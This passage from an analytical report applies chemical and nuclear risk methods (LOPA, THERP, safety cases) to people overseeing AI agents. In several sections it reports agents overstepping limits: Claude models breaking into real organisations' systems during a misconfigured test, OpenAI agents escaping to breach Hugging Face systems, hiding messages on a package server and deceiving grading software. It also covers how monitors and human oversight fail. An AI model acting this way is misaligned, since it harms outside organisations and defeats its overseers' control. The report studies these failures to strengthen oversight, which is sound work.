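| Lost skill makes oversight worse | None known | Bainbridge's argument |
| Careless approvals make agents harder to oversee | None known | Studies showing that users prefer and trust flattering chatbots |

The evidence from agent users thus supports a narrower claim, that people oversee agents poorly and perhaps worse as a session goes on. Any decline within a session might be tiredness that goes away with sleep rather than a loss of skill. To show that skills fade, researchers would have to test the same overseers repeatedly over months and compare them with people who do the work themselves.

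Two earlier findings also fit the argument poorly. In the study by Li and colleagues, technical experts were no better than other people at noticing that an agent was compromised. If expertise doesn't help people notice this, losing it can't do much harm there, though it may matter more when people are looking for errors. The second finding is that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often than new users do. They may have learned when to step in, but nobody has measured whether they interrupt at the right moments.

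Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that users will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts and leaves the user to keep track of a plan with many steps. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference from search engines means adapting will be harder, but it doesn't show that users will fail to adapt. The paper's evidence that people decline as they rely on agents consists largely of users' own reports and studies of other tools, including one that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI.

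Their warning about training also depends on how companies train their models. They note a shift from human feedback towards AI feedback, and worry that human feedback will no longer correct the models reliably. But with this shift, fewer careless human approvals would reach the training data.

Precautions make sense even without proof of all of this. Regular practice without AI, one of the proposed remedies, is a small burden compared with finding out during an outage that nobody on the team can repair the system by hand.

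### What incident reports can show about training

The incident collections don't record training, so they can't show whether it works. Wang and colleagues' counts give only a rough idea of where it might help. In 152 incidents everyone missed the error, and better-prepared people might have noticed some of these errors. Training people to spot errors would not have helped in the 60 incidents where the error was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it.

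Training appears mostly in companies' lists of remedies, as it did after the Kiro outage and the San Francisco blackout. Listing it as a remedy doesn't show that poor training caused the problem or that the new training works, and the hospital trial is a reason to doubt that it works. A thorough investigation can reveal more. The NTSB, for example, examined how Uber managed its operators as well as the crash itself.

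Reports occasionally identify the person, and some of these people, such as Grigorev and Yue, were experts. We can't conclude from such cases that expertise doesn't help, because the record leaves out the dangerous commands that experts refused.

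## How do other industries put a number on human action in a safety calculation?

Chemical plants and nuclear power stations also depend on people who seldom face a real emergency, and their engineers have spent decades estimating how often those people will fail. They express the estimate as a probability of failure on demand, where 0.1 means that a protection fails one time in ten when it is needed. Engineers use this scale for valves, software and people, so they can combine the numbers in one calculation.

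### Layer-of-protection analysis

Chemical companies often use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). A team takes one possible accident and one event that could trigger it, estimates how often the trigger occurs, and lists the protections that would all have to fail before the accident happened. It then multiplies:

frequency of harm = frequency of the trigger × probability of failure on demand of each layer.

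IEC (2003), the International Electrotechnical Commission's guidance on its safety standard IEC 61511, applies this to a reactor in which high pressure could rupture a column and start a fire. One possible trigger is a loss of cooling water.

| Trigger or layer | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss of cooling water | 0.1 a year |
| Rules on electrical equipment that could ignite the vapour | 0.1 |
| Automatic control that shuts off the steam | 0.1 |
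| Operator who answers an alarm and shuts off the steam | 0.1 |
| Restricted access to the area | 0.1 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 |
| Result | 0.0000001 a year |

The result is one such event in ten million years, a rate too low to check by observation. The plant had lost its cooling water once in 15 years, which the team rounded up to once in ten years. The team set several of the other values by judgment.

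A failure of the automatic steam control can also trigger the same accident. In that case, the control can't count as a protection, so the team leaves it out and the calculated frequency rises tenfold.

### When does an operator count as a layer?

IEC's table of typical values gives 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm, the same as for an ordinary automatic control loop. In the example, the team accepts 0.1 because an operator is always in the control room. The team counts the alarm as a separate layer because it runs on a different controller from the automatic steam shut-off. The second edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), keeps the method and the alarm example.

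A company can claim more than this, but only with much more work. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats an alarm claimed to cut risk by more than a factor of ten as part of a formal safety system that includes the operator. HSE's *Control systems* gives 0.01 as the best achievable figure for operators, and only where a company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking them.

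Even 0.1 comes with conditions. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, accept it without further calculation only if:

- the operator has at least 15 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act
- written instructions specify when to respond and how
- one person can carry out the response
- the operator can see whether it worked.

The operator must also be independent of the other layers and of whatever caused the problem. Someone who made the original mistake gets no credit for correcting it, because the tiredness, distraction or lack of knowledge that led to it may well persist. Faults that the operator has never seen and must work out are "beyond LOPA". HSL (2016), a presentation from HSE's laboratory, adds that HSE would refuse credit for an operator who has other demands on their time.

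Few of the overseers in the incidents described earlier would have qualified. Grigorev had combined the two projects himself before he let the agent destroy them. OpenAI's responders on June 27 faced a very unfamiliar fault, in which agents were passing messages through a package server. A developer who answers permission prompts while trying to finish a project has other demands on their time all day. An on-call engineer who gets an unmistakable alert and has written instructions to press a pause button would be more likely to qualify.

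Permission prompts would also make poor alarms. HSE advises that plants should not raise an alarm for anything that doesn't deserve the operator's attention, but almost every permission prompt concerns something harmless.

Companies are also supposed to test the 0.1 failure rate. Bridges and colleagues report drills at three companies, where a supervisor handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The operators passed all 98 drills, with average times of two to seven minutes against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. If the 98 drills are comparable, the true failure rate is probably below about 3%. But the companies ran only five to 12 drills for each alarm, and five passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. It takes 29 passes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1. The drills also didn't test whether operators would notice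 the alarm, because the card told them about it.

### Minimum times in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators use time limits as well as probabilities. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a plant's safety systems to work for about 30 minutes without anyone's help, according to its 2024 guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*. Any response needed sooner should be automatic. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for those elsewhere in the plant. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes a 1984 US standard that used simple time limits to help designers decide whether to automate a safety action or leave it to an operator.

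The reasoning behind ONR's 30 minutes is that people are most likely to err just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms they don't yet understand. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The 30 minutes start when the plant alerts the operator. Western European regulators count from the event itself, which leaves the operator less time if the alert is slow.

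Inspectors may accept a faster human response if the signal is clear and the action is simple. ONR's example is a crane driver, who is already paying attention and can make almost any fault safe by stopping the crane.

Under these rules, nobody would get credit for preventing a deletion that takes nine seconds. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, which fits the rules better. An inspector might doubt that responders could diagnose a strange alert in that time, but they don't need a diagnosis to pause the activity. Pausing is like stopping the crane, provided that the pause button works and stopping is safe.

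### Estimating a person's error rate with THERP

LOPA takes its 0.1 more or less off the shelf. Human reliability analysis tries to estimate the error rate for a particular task. One of its most widely used methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out in draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The final version followed in 1983. An analyst using THERP works through these steps:

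1. Split the job into small tasks, such as reading a gauge, choosing a valve and closing it.
2. Give each task a base error rate.
3. Adjust the rate for conditions such as stress and lack of time.
4. Raise it again if failing at an earlier task makes failing at this one more likely.
5. Combine the rates in a branching diagram to get the chance that the whole job fails.

People's reliability depends heavily on how much time they have. Bridges and colleagues cite Swain's estimate that control-room staff have a 90% chance of diagnosing a fault correctly if they have 10 minutes, and a 99% chance if they have 40.

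Their own method descends from THERP through a simpler one called SPAR-H, and it shows how the adjustments multiply. It starts from an error rate of 0.0008, the lowest they consider possible. For somebody who practises the response n times a year, they multiply this by

(250 / n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n / 1000)².

With practice once a year, the factor is about 27 and the error rate is 0.022. High stress doubles the error rate, and barely adequate time multiplies it by 10. Instructions that are at most 75% accurate, which Bridges and colleagues call normal for the industry, multiply it by 20. Such instructions alone would raise the error rate from 0.022 to 0.44, and Bridges and colleagues allow no credit for a human action with an error rate above 0.1.

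The second term of the formula further raises the error rate for people who do the same thing thousands of times a year. A developer who answers 100 permission prompts every working day answers about 25,000 a year, for which the formula gives an error rate of 0.2, too high for any credit. The formula was not designed for permission prompts, so the exact figure means little, but the increase with repetition is consistent with the evidence on approval fatigue.

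Experts disagree widely about some of these values. IEC's 2003 table puts the probability of human failure under stress at 0.5 to 1.0. *Item B-17*, a 1982 assessment by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, assumed 0.01 for trained and practised operators in the highly stressful early period, 0.001 later on, and 0.0001 for automatic controls. The two estimates for stress differ by a factor of at least 50, which is enough to change whether a plant looks safe.

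### Dependence, and a worked example

Multiplying error rates gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents attempt ten destructive actions a year. Permissions fail to stop one in 100, and a human approver misses one in ten of those that get through. The company can then expect

10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 harmful events a year,

or one a century.

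Now suppose that the approver also set the permissions. Somebody who wrongly believes that a password can't delete anything may give it to the agent and later approve a command that uses it. The two layers then fail for the same reason. THERP has five levels of dependence for such cases, and the analyst chooses one by considering, for example, how closely the tasks are related and how soon one follows the other. If p is the ordinary error rate, high dependence changes it to

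(1 + p) / 2.

This is halfway between the ordinary rate and certain failure. For the approver, it is (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55, so the company can expect 10 × 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.055 harmful events a year, or about one every 18 years.

| Dependence | Formula | Approver's miss rate | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
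| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

This approver would probably get no credit under the stricter independence rule that Bridges and colleagues apply in LOPA. The bottom row shows this case.

High dependence also limits how much training can help. If the approver improved from missing one request in ten to one in 100, the miss rate under high dependence would fall only from 0.55 to 0.505. Giving the approval to a colleague who misses one in ten, but doesn't share the mistaken belief, would cut the miss rate to 0.1.

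THERP's dependence formulas have a weak basis. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook documented no reason for its values and recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park treat dependence as a percentage, where 0% means none, 50% is THERP's high level and 100% is complete. They estimated it for eight pairs of actions from students' errors on a reactor simulator and got values from 20% to 100%. Each estimate relies on one or two occasions when a student failed at both actions. The eight include no pairs without such a double failure, which may make dependence look stronger than it usually is.

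Anthropic's experiment allows a similar estimate for AI agents, because its testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands but only about 5% of those that auto mode missed. By Yang and Park's definition, the dependence is 1 − 5/13.6, or about 60%, which is above THERP's high level. This estimate is based on six commands, so anything from 20% to 85% is plausible. Nobody had given the testers and the software a shared false belief. Presumably the same commands looked harmless to both, so using different people or programs for the two layers doesn't by itself make them independent.

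### Does the method suit AI agents?

The numbers come from control rooms, where operators have trained for a limited set of alarms. US rules require nuclear operators to take yearly tests on abnormal procedures, but most people who approve an agent's commands face no similar requirement. If the approver's miss rate were 86%, like that of Anthropic's testers, instead of 10%, the invented company could expect 0.086 harmful events a year even if the layers were independent. The approver would then prevent only about one in seven of the events that would otherwise happen.

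A permission setting also fails differently from a valve. A failure rate of one in 100 could describe 99 companies whose passwords never allow deletion and one whose password always does. That one company should expect 10 × 1 × 0.1 = 1 harmful event a year, although using the average rate would give one a century. The average may be useful to an insurer, but the company can't learn much about its own risk until somebody checks the password.

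Agents are also faster and more varied than the equipment in a plant. Traditional risk assessment assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system could fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes this assumption as a poor fit for AI systems that work in open-ended settings. A refused agent may try again. If an approver has a one-in-ten chance of missing a dangerous request each time, and the agent submits five versions of it, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The approver's chance of missing a request may change between attempts, though, because a person who has just refused one may look harder at the next, or may give in.

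Unlike an overheating reactor, an agent may make its request look harmless. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists manipulation by a model's outputs among the weaknesses of human oversight, along with alert fatigue and time pressure. If training on people's approvals makes agents harder to oversee, as Mitchell and colleagues fear, the miss rate could rise with each new model. Miss rates measured with cooperative agents would then be a poor guide to the rates for deceptive ones.

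LOPA also has critics within its own industry. *LOPA*, a paper from a chemical engineering symposium, argues that the method looks simple enough for anyone to use and can give a false sense of security.

For agents, the conditions for granting credit seem more useful than the 0.1 itself. A company can check whether an approver is independent, has enough time and has clear instructions, even if it doesn't know how often that person makes mistakes. The multiplication is still a good way to compare options, such as adding a second approver or using a password with narrower access, as long as nobody takes the final figure literally.

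### Recent attempts, and the missing data

No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply LOPA or THERP directly to the people who oversee AI agents. The closest is *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), which treats safety as the joint reliability of a person and an AI system looking for the same hazards. In its example, a researcher finds 80% of hazards and an AI assistant finds 70%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The paper argues that a person and an AI system make different kinds of mistake, which would justify the multiplication. At THERP's high-dependence level, the figure would be 0.2 × 0.65 = 13%. The AI system in this example also checks for hazards rather than causing them.

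*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a structured way to estimate risks from AI systems, and names their adaptability and inscrutability among the main difficulties. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a probabilistic guarantee for each layer of an agent's software. The architecture limits which tools the agent may use and how long it may run before a checkpoint. If conditions move outside the approved range, the system restricts the agent's plan or a person takes over. Any estimate of the whole system's safety would therefore need a failure rate for that person. The process industry would give no risk-reduction credit for a person suddenly taking over an unfamiliar task.

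To do the calculation properly, a company would need to know:

- how often its agents attempt each kind of destructive action, including the attempts that software blocks
- how often each software control lets such an action through
- how often its own overseers miss one during normal work, and how long they take
- how often the layers fail together.

The last item requires companies to change what they record. When permissions block an action, usually nobody finds out whether the approver would have refused it too. A company could show approvers some of the blocked requests and record whether they refuse them, without carrying out any they approve.

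Measuring an overseer's miss rate from real dangers alone would take too long. If two requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a company would need about 14,500 requests to see 29 dangerous ones, the minimum for supporting a claimed miss rate of 0.1. Claiming 0.01 would take 299 dangerous requests with no misses, or about 150,000 requests in total. Planted test cases would speed this up, but because of the low-prevalence effect, the measured miss rate would be too low unless the company kept the tests rare or left them in place permanently.

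Measurements of human oversight should also cover more than misses. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection and time, along with the quality of interventions, the overseer's mental load and how well the system recovers. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) would add near-misses and whether reviewers were able to change the outcome.

Similar agents can send considerably different amounts of work to overseers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company that replaced one with the other could change its overseers' workload by about a third, and would have to measure the overseers' miss rate again.

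## What does a purely technical safety claim leave out?

Chemical companies include the operator in their safety calculations, with a failure rate and a time limit. Companies that run AI agents often mention only a sandbox, a permission setting or a monitoring program in their safety claims, and leave out the people who keep these controls working. Such a claim can become false a month after it is written because an engineer has changed a setting.

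An assurance claim is a conclusion that a system is safe enough for a given use, together with the evidence for it. Industries such as nuclear power, railways and offshore oil set out these claims in a safety case, which contains a top claim, an argument that breaks it into smaller claims, evidence for each smaller claim, and the assumptions under which the argument holds. Human work usually belongs among the assumptions, where it is easy to leave out.

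### An agent that "cannot delete production data"

Suppose a company argues that its coding agent is safe because the agent's only database password allows reading but not deleting. It offers as evidence a copy of the password's permissions and a test in which the agent tried to delete records 500 times and failed every time. The company adds that it would notice any deletion within minutes and could restore the data from last night's backup.

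All of this may be correct, but it stays correct only if people keep doing certain jobs.

| What the claim relies on | Who has to do what | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| The password doesn't allow deletion | An administrator sets the permissions correctly and checks them after each change | The agent may be able to delete data, and nobody can tell by looking at it |
| The password is still valid | An engineer renews it every 90 days with the same limits | The agent stops, and a hurried developer may lend it a more powerful password |
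| The agent can't find another password | Developers keep passwords out of files that it can read | The agent can use whatever it finds, as at PocketOS |
| An alert reports deleted records | The engineer on call reads it and stops the agent | The agent carries on |
| The backup works | Somebody regularly restores one as a test | The company finds out after a deletion |

Only the first three rows are relevant to the claim that the agent "cannot" delete anything. Alerts and backups matter only after the agent has deleted something, so they support the weaker claim that no deletion would be permanent.

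*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under stated constraints. "The agent cannot delete production data" asserts safety directly. The company could much more easily defend "The agent cannot delete production data as long as its password is read-only and it cannot get to any other password," and readers would then know which conditions to check.

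### Wrong settings that nobody noticed

In some recent cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, which an outside partner had built, was misconfigured and connected to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in four cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour, including a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

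Finding the cases also depended on people. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It had relied on AI agents for the search so that it could disclose incidents quickly, but the search missed another set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

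The second failure concerned chatbots rather than agents. Anthropic uses classifiers to block answers that could help someone make biological weapons. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it published its previous risk assessment in February, and later downgraded that assessment.

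A small calculation shows how much an unnoticed gap matters. Suppose that a software control misses one dangerous action in 10,000 while it is on, and that someone switches it off by mistake once in ten years. If nobody notices for 11 months, the control is off for 11 of 120 months, or 9.2% of the time. Its probability of failure on demand is

0.092 + 0.908 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.092.

That is hardly better than the 0.1 that chemical companies assume for a human operator, and improving the software would make almost no difference. If an automatic test detected the mistake within a day and shut down the agent until somebody fixed it, the control would be off for only one day in 3,650, and the probability would fall to about 0.0004. The numbers are invented except for the 11 months, but any control that works very well when it is on but goes unchecked for long periods gives a similar result.

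### Can a robotaxi reject bad advice?

All seven robotaxi and trucking companies that Senator Markey questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Markey's office thinks the Austin school bus case casts doubt on this, because the Waymo followed a remote assistant's wrong answer.

Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality" or creates a safety risk. Waymo made a weaker claim, that its software "can also reject RA [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate". The Austin case doesn't contradict Waymo's claim, which would be true even if a car rejected only one bad answer in a hundred, but it does show how little that claim guarantees. Nobody has reported a Zoox car doing what the Waymo did in Austin.

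The assurance that the software can reject an assistant's mistake is more believable for some mistakes than for others. If an assistant suggests a path through a parked truck, the car's sensors detect the truck and the software can refuse. But the car sends an assistant a question when its software has not settled the matter, so the software then has the weakest grounds for rejecting an answer. To reject the answer "No" in Austin, the Waymo's software would have needed fairly high confidence that the answer was yes.

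Companies could test how a car responds to human mistakes without putting anyone at risk. They could replay thousands of recorded scenes in a simulator, deliberately give the car wrong answers, and count how often it follows them. The rejection rate for each type of question would be evidence of how well the car catches a person's mistakes. Markey's office reports no such figures from any of the companies.

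Several companies also said their vehicles are often designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they can't communicate with an assistant in time. Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can pull over without the assistant's guidance. During the San Francisco blackout, some Waymos stopped in traffic while they waited for an answer, which supports the objection.

### Would an earlier page have stopped the attack?

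OpenAI now runs software that monitors its agents' reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI says that if the current version had been running in July, it would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

This is probably true, but incomplete. The models' reasoning was very explicit when they tried to deceive the grading software, and none of the tampering that OpenAI found affected the records its monitors read. An alert based on such reasoning would also have been harder to dismiss than the port scan of June 27. It would have gone out by Friday, July 10, at the latest, whereas the three real alerts all came on weekends. More than a day was ample time to pause a test.

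However, OpenAI is testing the monitor on an incident it already knows in detail. The company writes that hindsight made it better at finding this type of behaviour in old records, but it doesn't say whether it used the same lessons to build the monitor. If it did, the July incident is a poor test of whether the monitor can catch new incidents. A better test would use incidents that nobody drew on when building the monitor, and would also count false alarms.

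OpenAI's claim also covers only what happens until the page goes out, but the harm would have continued until somebody halted the runs. On June 27, staff received an alert and let the run continue. The new 30-minute rule makes a pause more likely, but OpenAI has published no results from drills or real alerts to show how much more likely.

Four things have to go right between the agents' first suspicious action and a stop. The monitor must flag the action, somebody must answer the page, that person must decide to pause, and the pause must reach every run. With invented probabilities of 99%, 95%, 80% and 90%, the chance of a successful stop is

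0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 68%.

A perfect monitor would raise this chance only to 68.4%. If software paused the runs as soon as the monitor raised a grave alert, nobody would have to answer or decide, and the chance would be 0.99 × 0.90 = 89%. OpenAI is building more limited software that would end an evaluation only if nobody answers the page. If it always worked, it would raise the chance to about 72% with these numbers. It would not have helped on June 27, because staff did respond.

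### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) looks more like a safety case than most company documents. Its section on the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend, contains eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The fifth is that catastrophic harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about, or that appears only in certain contexts, is "likely to be mitigated".

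An appendix on monitoring distinguishes measures that block an agent's action, such as sandboxes, classifiers and reviews of code changes, from checks made after the agent has acted. These checks prevent harm only if a person or other software responds before the damage becomes irreversible.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's security content, notes that the monitoring does not cover everything and that people review about 50 agent runs a week by hand. Whether 50 is enough depends on how staff choose them. If they picked runs at random and one run in 1,000 was dangerous, the week's sample would contain a dangerous run only about 5% of the time. They would find far more if software selected the most suspicious runs for them, but then they would never see a run that the software had wrongly passed.

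In October, three METR researchers reviewed the section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

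On this reading, the conclusion depends much more on the first claim than on the fifth. That is acceptable for these models, but as new models become more capable, the case for safety will have to rely more on monitoring and the people who respond to it, the part METR trusted less.

METR's reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Because of these examples, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

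Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's document. They did not test the monitors or measure how quickly staff respond to an alert, so the strength of the human part of the monitoring remains largely unknown.

### When can a claim do without operators?

Software controls are faster and more consistent than people. A permission check takes milliseconds, and only a software control is fast enough to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. It also works the same way at any hour, even after 10,000 harmless requests.

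A company can also test software far more thoroughly than it can test people. If an agent tries 10,000 times overnight to delete a record and always fails, the company can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than 0.03% of the time. Drilling a responder 10,000 times, at 15 minutes each, would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

Some claims can therefore be almost independent of operators, though not of designers. Going by the cases so far, this seems to need four conditions:

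- The agent has no access to what it could harm. A filter or an instruction that restrains an agent with access is not enough.
- Neither the agent nor an employee in a hurry can change the control.
- If the control breaks, or nobody can confirm that it works, the agent stops.
- Software repeats the tests after every change to the system and whenever the company adopts a more capable model.

An agent that works on a copy of the data, on a machine with no route to any other network, can meet all four. It couldn't delete a customer's records even if every responder went home, so its owners could fairly make that claim without mentioning anyone on call.

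An agent whose job is to remove cancelled orders from a live database fails the first condition because it needs the power to delete. Its owners can limit how many records it deletes and delay each deletion by a day. But the delay helps only if someone checks the list of deletions during that day, so the safety claim again depends on a person. Much of the work companies want from agents is of this kind.

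Companies most easily neglect the fourth condition. OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face incident that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough. Gaps open through human error, because several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks, or because an engineer doesn't realise that a change affects security. OpenAI wants companies to have their own AI agents attack the system continuously to check that each guarantee still holds, which replaces a human measure, the periodic audit, with a software control.

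Anthropic is doing something similar for the second condition by building controls that prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, according to its August post.

Even very thorough tests cover only the attempts that a person or program thought of. The agents at OpenAI escaped through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the maker of Artifactory knew about, and 10,000 failed attempts by a weaker agent would not have revealed them. The 0.03% above applies only to the kinds of attempt in the test. The possibility of unknown flaws is a good reason to remove access rather than guard it, because an agent can't exploit a flaw in a connection that doesn't exist.

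### The human actions a claim should list

Most safety claims about useful agents will fail at least one of the four conditions. The sensible response is to keep the technical claim and list each human action it relies on. For each action, readers need to know who performs it, how much time they have, how often people have succeeded at it in realistic tests, and what happens if no one acts.

The table applies this to two real cases and to the invented company with the coding agent.

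| Human action | Person | Time allowed | Measured success | If no one acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause an evaluation after a grave alert | OpenAI's paged safety, security and research staff | 30 minutes to rule out a real problem | Not published | The run continues, until OpenAI finishes the software that would end it |
| Answer a Waymo's question about a school bus | Any free remote assistant | No published limit; answers take seconds on average | Waymo measures correctness but has not published it | The vehicle is supposed to remain safe |
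| Restore a deleted database (invented) | The database administrator on call | Four hours | 11 of 12 monthly drills | The service stays down, but a copy survives in another account |

The last column is often the most informative. If the agent stops when nobody acts, a staff shortage delays the company's work. If the agent carries on, the same shortage can cause harm, and the company needs much better evidence about its staff. The column for success matters most where people could act but may choose not to, as on June 27. In the Waymo row, the company would have to state what the car does when somebody gives a wrong answer, as happened in Austin, as well as what it does when nobody answers.

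A list of the human actions that a safety claim depends on would never end without a cut-off, since every control depends even on somebody paying the electricity bill. A reasonable rule is to list an action if, without it, the claim could become false before anything else stopped the agent. This rule includes renewing a password with the right limits but leaves out paying the electricity bill, because a power cut would also stop the agent.

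Companies may also object that the list would help attackers, for example by revealing that only one person is on call on Sundays. Companies could name roles rather than people in the public version and give the staffing figures only to regulators or outside reviewers.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the list. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered a different question, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Knowing how long staff take to respond to an alert would hardly help them do that. Anthropic did let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on them. The same rule would suit human actions, because readers could at least see that a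 claim relied on some action whose details were secret.

### Do existing templates ask for this?

No safety-case template published in 2025 or 2026 seems to require all four entries for each human action, though some have places where a company could put them.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Besides claims, arguments and evidence, the safety case has warrants, which state what a step in the argument depends on, and defeaters, which record what could undermine a claim. "The engineer on call answers within 30 minutes" would fit well as a warrant, and "the same engineer is handling 20 other alerts" as a defeater. But a writer who doesn't think of the engineer can complete every part of the safety case without mentioning the engineer at all.

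The conclusion of the RobotCorp case is also unusually careful. It is that a case for deploying the agent safely could be made once RobotCorp has put the specified controls in place and produced the evidence, not that the agent is safe to deploy now. Companies could treat untested human actions the same way, by making a safety claim conditional on drills showing that staff can do what the claim requires.

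*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes data from real operation, such as logs and monitoring records, as a type of evidence. Response times and restore test results would qualify. But as with warrants, a company can use this category without including any evidence about people.

Operators in chemical plants must meet conditions that go further than either template before they count as a safeguard. OpenAI's new rules for responders are not a safety case, but they already include the time limit for a pause, and they will include the named decision-maker and the automatic fallback once they are complete. OpenAI would then only have to add how often its staff respond correctly.

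Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

Cotra's objection is much weaker for the human actions. A company doesn't need a theory of misalignment to check whether an engineer answered a page within 30 minutes, because the paging system records the time. Nor does it need one to check whether a backup restored properly or how many of 12 planted alerts led to a pause. Companies could standardise and publish these figures now, while researchers are still working out how to measure the models.

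## How should the job of overseeing agents be designed?

A safety claim may depend on an engineer pausing an agent within 30 minutes of an alert. Whether the engineer does so depends largely on how the company has set up the job. An engineer who needs a manager's permission, or who last time got into trouble for pausing an agent unnecessarily, may well let the agent keep running.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

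Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only with all of the following:

- Causal power: they can change what the system does or limit its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: they know enough to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
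- Self-control: they can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Somebody who is exhausted, or whose job is so dull that their mind wanders, can't.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the interests of users and others.

Sterz and colleagues reached these conditions by argument, not by experiment, but earlier cases fit them well.

| Condition | Who arguably lacked it | What the job should include |
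|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Summer Yue, who couldn't stop her email agent from her phone | A working stop control, and authority to use it without permission |
| Epistemic access | The OpenAI leaders who didn't know about the message board when the evaluations restarted | A display that shows the facts needed for the decision |
| Self-control | The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe | A limit on workload and on time spent watching |
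| Fitting intentions | Developers who approve commands while trying to finish their own task | No penalty for false alarms, and no personal stake in a yes |

On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff could apparently only advise, but under the company's new rules, the person who answers the most serious alerts can end the experiment. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, cancel its credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result before anyone relies on it. Anyone on duty should be able to order a stop alone, since an unnecessary one usually wastes some time, but restarting should require a second person and a written account of what went wrong because a mistaken restart can cause the harm that the stop prevented.

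Giving people written authority doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, and many promise not to blame them for doing so. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the others end in a normal landing, which presumably teaches crews that they can continue.

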